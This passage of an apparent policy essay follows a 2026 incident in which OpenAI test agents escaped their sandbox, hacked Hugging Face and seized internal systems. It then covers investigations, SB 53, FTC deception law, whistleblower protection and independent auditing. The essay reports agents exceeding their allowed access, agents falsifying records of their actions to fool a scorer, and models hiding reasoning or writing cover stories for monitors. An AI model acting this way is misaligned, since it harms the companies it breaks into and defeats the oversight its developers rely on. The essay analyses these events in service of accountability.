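OpenAI had also asked for an outside review. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, wrote it with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had posted the list of questions in July. The three took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

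The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the reviewers saw came from the final week.

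The agreement excluded from review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The dates it covered did not include the events of May or OpenAI's discovery of the attack. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. The public therefore has independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed and when. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" was still an open question.

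This was much less than METR had recommended. A few weeks earlier, it had called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents or review the developer's investigation in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said these researchers should be able to run the models involved, search the training data and judge whether the planned fixes would work. It accepted that such an inquiry could take months and that a narrower one could get basic facts out faster.

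The reviewers could not run the model that led the attack. They also had so much data that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating, for much of their analysis. They checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers could describe the scope and say whether anything important was missing, and they reported no important omissions beyond the gaps they marked in the text. OpenAI invited them back twice when their data proved inadequate, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Even within these limits, the review contradicted OpenAI's July account of the agents' motive. A reviewer who depends on the company for access can evidently still correct it on questions the company has agreed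 to open to review.

### Investigations by the states

Ten days after Reuters published its report, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. They relied heavily on the report, quoting its passages about the agent's notes and the disconnected monitoring. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and demanded that it stop all such tests until it could show it ran them safely. They also told it not to punish whistleblowers.

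The attorneys general listed the records that OpenAI had to preserve, including any about when it learned of the intrusion and any about its public statements. If they sue, they could find out who drafted OpenAI's sentence about discovering the activity internally, and what that person knew.

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he had helped clear the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. The Federal Trade Commission has its own inquiry.

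Officials responded much faster to the intrusion than they had to the Midas Project's complaint in February. That complaint alleged that a safeguard was missing, and assessing it required a close reading of two technical documents. The Hugging Face case involved a victim, stolen data and a report to the FBI, and attorneys general have long experience with data breaches. OpenAI disclosed its own involvement, but Reuters reported the detail that made the company look negligent, and the letter of 3 August relied on that detail.

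### The law that did not apply

SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August a deputy director of that office told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until they have the information a report would contain.

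The timing of the hearing illustrates their objection. The state had to take a position before Wijk and colleagues published evidence, sixteen days after the hearing, that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. That evidence bears directly on deception, though it might not have changed the official's answer, because the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's scorer and not people.

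On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or testing and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed a stricter bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. However, it had backed stronger versions of the law in New York and Illinois before this request.

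Calvin welcomed the request because many legislators are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was less impressed. He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. The request also came near the end of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether any amendment could pass in time.

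OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident was narrow, covering conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, but the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, in which they read 956 stored secrets according to Axios, probably would not. Much of what staff saw in May and June probably would not qualify either. An early report of those incidents might have given Hugging Face some warning.

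Either self-interest or sincere concern could lead OpenAI to make such a request. Disclosing the incident had hurt OpenAI, and the law would have allowed its rivals to keep a similar one secret. Requiring every large developer to report incidents would expose those rivals to the same harm, much as Meta stood to gain if other platforms accepted the same limits on teenagers.

### Changes at OpenAI and disclosures by rivals

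OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, locked away the main model and tightened internet access across its research systems. According to The Next Web, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training.

Publicity may have led OpenAI to go further than it otherwise would have, but the company had strong reasons to act anyway. The agents had seized parts of its own infrastructure, and it could see the danger without press coverage. The improvement was still incomplete in October, when outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The company then extended the monitoring.

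The incident also seems to have led competitors to disclose more. When KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had said publicly that a model had escaped its test environment. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had incidents they had not disclosed. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both announced that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

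It is not obvious why the companies disclosed these incidents instead of keeping a defensive silence. After OpenAI's announcement, a similar admission from a rival was less shocking and therefore less damaging. The companies may also have searched their logs for this kind of incident for the first time. And each break-in had a victim who might find the evidence first, as Hugging Face had, so keeping quiet was riskier than it would be for a failure that left no trace outside the company.

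OpenAI has sometimes disclosed incidents without that pressure. On 20 July, the day before its announcement about Hugging Face, it described pausing another model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. But Mission Local reports that Reuters later tied the company to a May incident it had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 had not required anyone to report that incident either.

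## What law, auditors and protected employees add to publicity

On 29 September 2026, technology leaders signed an accord at the White House under which the AI industry would regulate itself. News emerged a day later that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The accord depends on companies keeping their promises, while the FTC can force them to hand over records. Researchers have tested how well companies keep such promises without legal compulsion, most thoroughly in the chemical industry.

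### The chemical industry polices itself

Americans' opinion of chemical companies fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish one company from another, so the worst companies damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 its American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but not by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

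In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used a federal database of toxic emissions to study 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than firms that stayed out.

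It is not certain that members improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that comparison relies on only the few firms that joined or left partway through. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. But King and Lenox did not find faster improvement among members in any version of the analysis. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress since joining even if the programme had contributed nothing.

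King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen" that let a company with a poor record do little and still look much like one that had worked hard. They argue that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and give nuclear power as an example. The nuclear industry's association twice passed its own findings about a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

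The study was itself a public exposure, and the chemical industry responded to it. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care pointed to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research had directly helped improve Responsible Care. From 2005, members had to get certified by an outside body.

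Certification does not seem to have helped much. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A likely reason is that the programme's standards mostly covered how companies managed their plants. A certifier can confirm that a plant has a procedure for reducing waste without finding out whether the plant emits any less.

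Some companies keep promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if the plants had promised without being explicitly threatened with punishment. A plant that promises only to end a threat may lose interest once the threat is gone. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

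The AI companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments faced no explicit penalty for refusing, which is a good sign in this study. But no regulator was inspecting them or their competitors, and such promises probably have the least effect on the companies with the worst records.

### What counts as deception

Consumer-protection law can punish a company for breaking its word even if no AI law applies. Under the test that the FTC (2016) restated from its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was injured (Fair, 2019) or that the company meant to deceive, whereas SB 53's ban on false statements exempts a company that spoke reasonably and in good faith.

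The FTC generally leaves alone vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because consumers do not take it literally. No record could disprove a developer's claim that a new model is "our most responsible yet". But the claim that "the UK AI Security Institute tested this model for three weeks before release" is false if the tester, the duration or the timing is wrong, and a critic can check all three. A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Each detail that makes a safety statement more useful to the public therefore gives a lawyer another reason to remove that detail.

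A literally true statement can still be legally deceptive if it leaves a false impression. Google said its models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI", although the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The rule is meant for statements of this kind, but whether this one broke the law would depend on how reasonable consumers understood it and whether it mattered to them.

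That second condition makes deception law weaker for the gravest risks. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares whether it encourages self-harm, but a business choosing a coding model may not care whether the developer overstated its safeguards against biological weapons, since the likely victims are strangers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material, but a company can try to show that buyers ignored them. Like the market, deception law is therefore somewhat weak against false claims about harm to third parties. SB 53 does not require that a false statement matter to buyers.

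A developer could also argue that the FTC has no authority over a safety framework or a chief executive's essay because neither is commercial speech. The commission decides whether speech is commercial one case at a time, using factors it set out in a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

Even a company that loses may pay little the first time. The FTC can ask a court to order the company to stop, but usually cannot fine it for a first deceptive statement. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the commission's easiest way to recover customers' money. Heavy penalties come when a company violates an earlier order. Facebook paid no fine in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

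The FTC could make vague claims riskier. It already warns advertisers against calling a product "eco-friendly" without qualification, because buyers infer specific benefits that the seller probably cannot prove. Similar guidance on calling an AI model "safe" would give companies a reason to say what they mean by it, though they could still choose to say nothing about safety.

Investors have a separate remedy. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so shareholders can sue if a materially false safety statement misled them. A false claim about harm to other people could matter to investors if that harm would lead to lawsuits or a ban. But courts dismiss vague praise in these cases too, and the law compensates investors for their losses, not the people who were harmed.

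### The FTC's demands and the states' suits

An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September but declined to say more (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to question outside AI organisations and senior executives. These details come from one unnamed person. Later in October, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had said the inquiry could bring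 significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The request for marketing materials alongside incident records matters most for safety statements. FTC staff can compare a company's public claims with its own account of what happened, which journalists and watchdogs have been able to do only through leaks. The inquiry had reached no public finding by early December. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the demands came amid growing public concern about advanced models, so publicity may have helped prompt them. But the companies disclosed several of the incidents themselves.

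On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

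Investigators can check the claim in OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT has protections for particular ages, and they can test how well those protections work. The reply also calls the protections "industry-leading", which is vague, would be hard to disprove, and could be true even if every company's protections were poor.

None of the states has yet proved its allegations. The alleged victims were using the product, so the states' cases fit deception law much better than a complaint about a missing safeguard against rogue models would. State law can also punish a first offence more harshly than federal law, as Meta found in New Mexico. But that case took more than two years to reach a verdict, and a developer can release many new models in that time.

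### Which employees the law protects

Investigators need to know which records to ask for, and employees can tell them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports, so one like OpenAI's old exit agreement could not lawfully stop a protected employee from reporting. These employees can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

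These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors and most engineers and sales staff, even those who come across the crucial document. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. An engineer outside the safety teams could therefore report that the company had broken its SB 53 framework, but might have no protection for reporting a serious danger that the framework did not mention.

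The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of that act. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of European law, so a broken voluntary promise does not qualify by itself. Most staff at the leading American developers also work under American contracts, and a researcher fired in San Francisco probably could not rely on the directive.

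SB 53 does not protect anyone for talking to a reporter, but many people do it anyway. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

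Wright (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that the sources were anonymous. That so many people said similar things is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but much weaker evidence that any particular safety statement is false, because readers cannot see the tests or judge how well each source knows them. The companies could answer in general terms, without having to explain a document as Meta did when Reuters obtained its chatbot rules. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

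Legal protection might not have produced better evidence, since some sources may have wanted to avoid angering colleagues or revealing trade secrets. But someone who can safely give a test log to the attorney general has an option besides being quoted anonymously or staying silent.

Employees will matter even more if companies keep their most powerful models for internal use, an idea that Mills describes. Outside researchers could not test those models the way Buolamwini tested gender classifiers, and the public would not notice a missing system card for a model it did not know existed. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries.

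A few employees have so much bargaining power that they have little need for legal protection. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) relays a report that a small group of elite researchers openly challenges executives, and that any deal a company makes with the government or its rivals must satisfy them too. These researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world and their employers badly want to keep them, whereas a contractor who reviews chatbot conversations can be replaced in a week. Bargaining power therefore gives the most protection to people who already have the most influence, and only while the companies still need them.

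### Auditors whom the company does not choose

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who reports unfavorable findings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies lose that power. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Factories could reportedly buy an audit report for $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would have cost.

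The researchers worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
- A separate team made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings.
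- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the separate team.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below that limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest people. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the biggest reductions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

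The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. It also took place in a single Indian state, where the regulator did punish polluters. Even so, it helps explain the disappointing results of certification in the chemical industry. Calling in outsiders may achieve little unless they measure the harm itself, have no reason to please the company, and report to someone who will act.

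AI developers' current arrangements meet few of these conditions. OpenAI did not pay the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it helped set their questions and controlled their access. Under an arrangement like Gujarat's, a public body would choose the reviewers, pay them from a fund that all developers contributed to, and send a second team to repeat some of the work. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

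Such audits would work best for claims of fact. If a developer says it monitors every training run, two auditors with the same logs should reach the same answer, just as two technicians sampling the same chimney should. Whether a model is below a danger threshold is a matter of judgement, so the auditors could easily disagree. A second opinion would still be useful, but a regulator could not dock the first auditor's pay because the second disagreed.

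### Who should write the standards

Gallagher argues that audits will achieve little if companies write the standards that auditors apply. She compares AI with accounting, where a non-profit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for "regulatory markets", in which private bodies would compete to develop ways of meeting goals that the government sets.

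| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Each developer writes its own framework | The attorney general, after a tip or suspicion | In force |
| Audits of company frameworks | Each developer | Independent auditors | Not required by SB 53; a new institute, AVERI, is developing methods |
| Standards board | Outside experts, overseen by a regulator | Independent auditors | Proposal |
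| Regulatory markets | Government sets the goals, licensed private bodies the methods | The private bodies, overseen by government | Proposal |

The main objection to fixed standards is that AI changes too quickly for them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, though they think California needs stronger institutions for evaluating models.

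xAI's 50% rule supports the objection, because critics thought its test largely irrelevant to catastrophic risk. A law that had required every developer to meet it in 2025 would have made them all work on the wrong problem. A standards board could revise such a rule faster than a legislature could, but it might still be a year behind the models.

The objection is much weaker against disclosure rules. These could require a developer to state when outside testers received a model, what access they had, which tests it left out, and whether it had changed its framework since the last release. Such requirements would have made sense for GPT-4 in 2023 and still would for the models of late 2026. They would also have required Google and OpenAI to answer most of the questions that reporters and watchdogs asked them without success.

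Finding independent people to write and check standards may be harder than keeping the standards current. One contributor to the study by Singer and colleagues has since joined Anthropic, and another, Dean Ball, who has argued against prescriptive standards, has joined OpenAI. A third now works for the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. Their moves do not discredit their arguments, but a standards board would have to recruit from the same small group, and the companies can pay far more.

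In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress agreed, California might no longer be able to enforce even the rules companies wrote for themselves.
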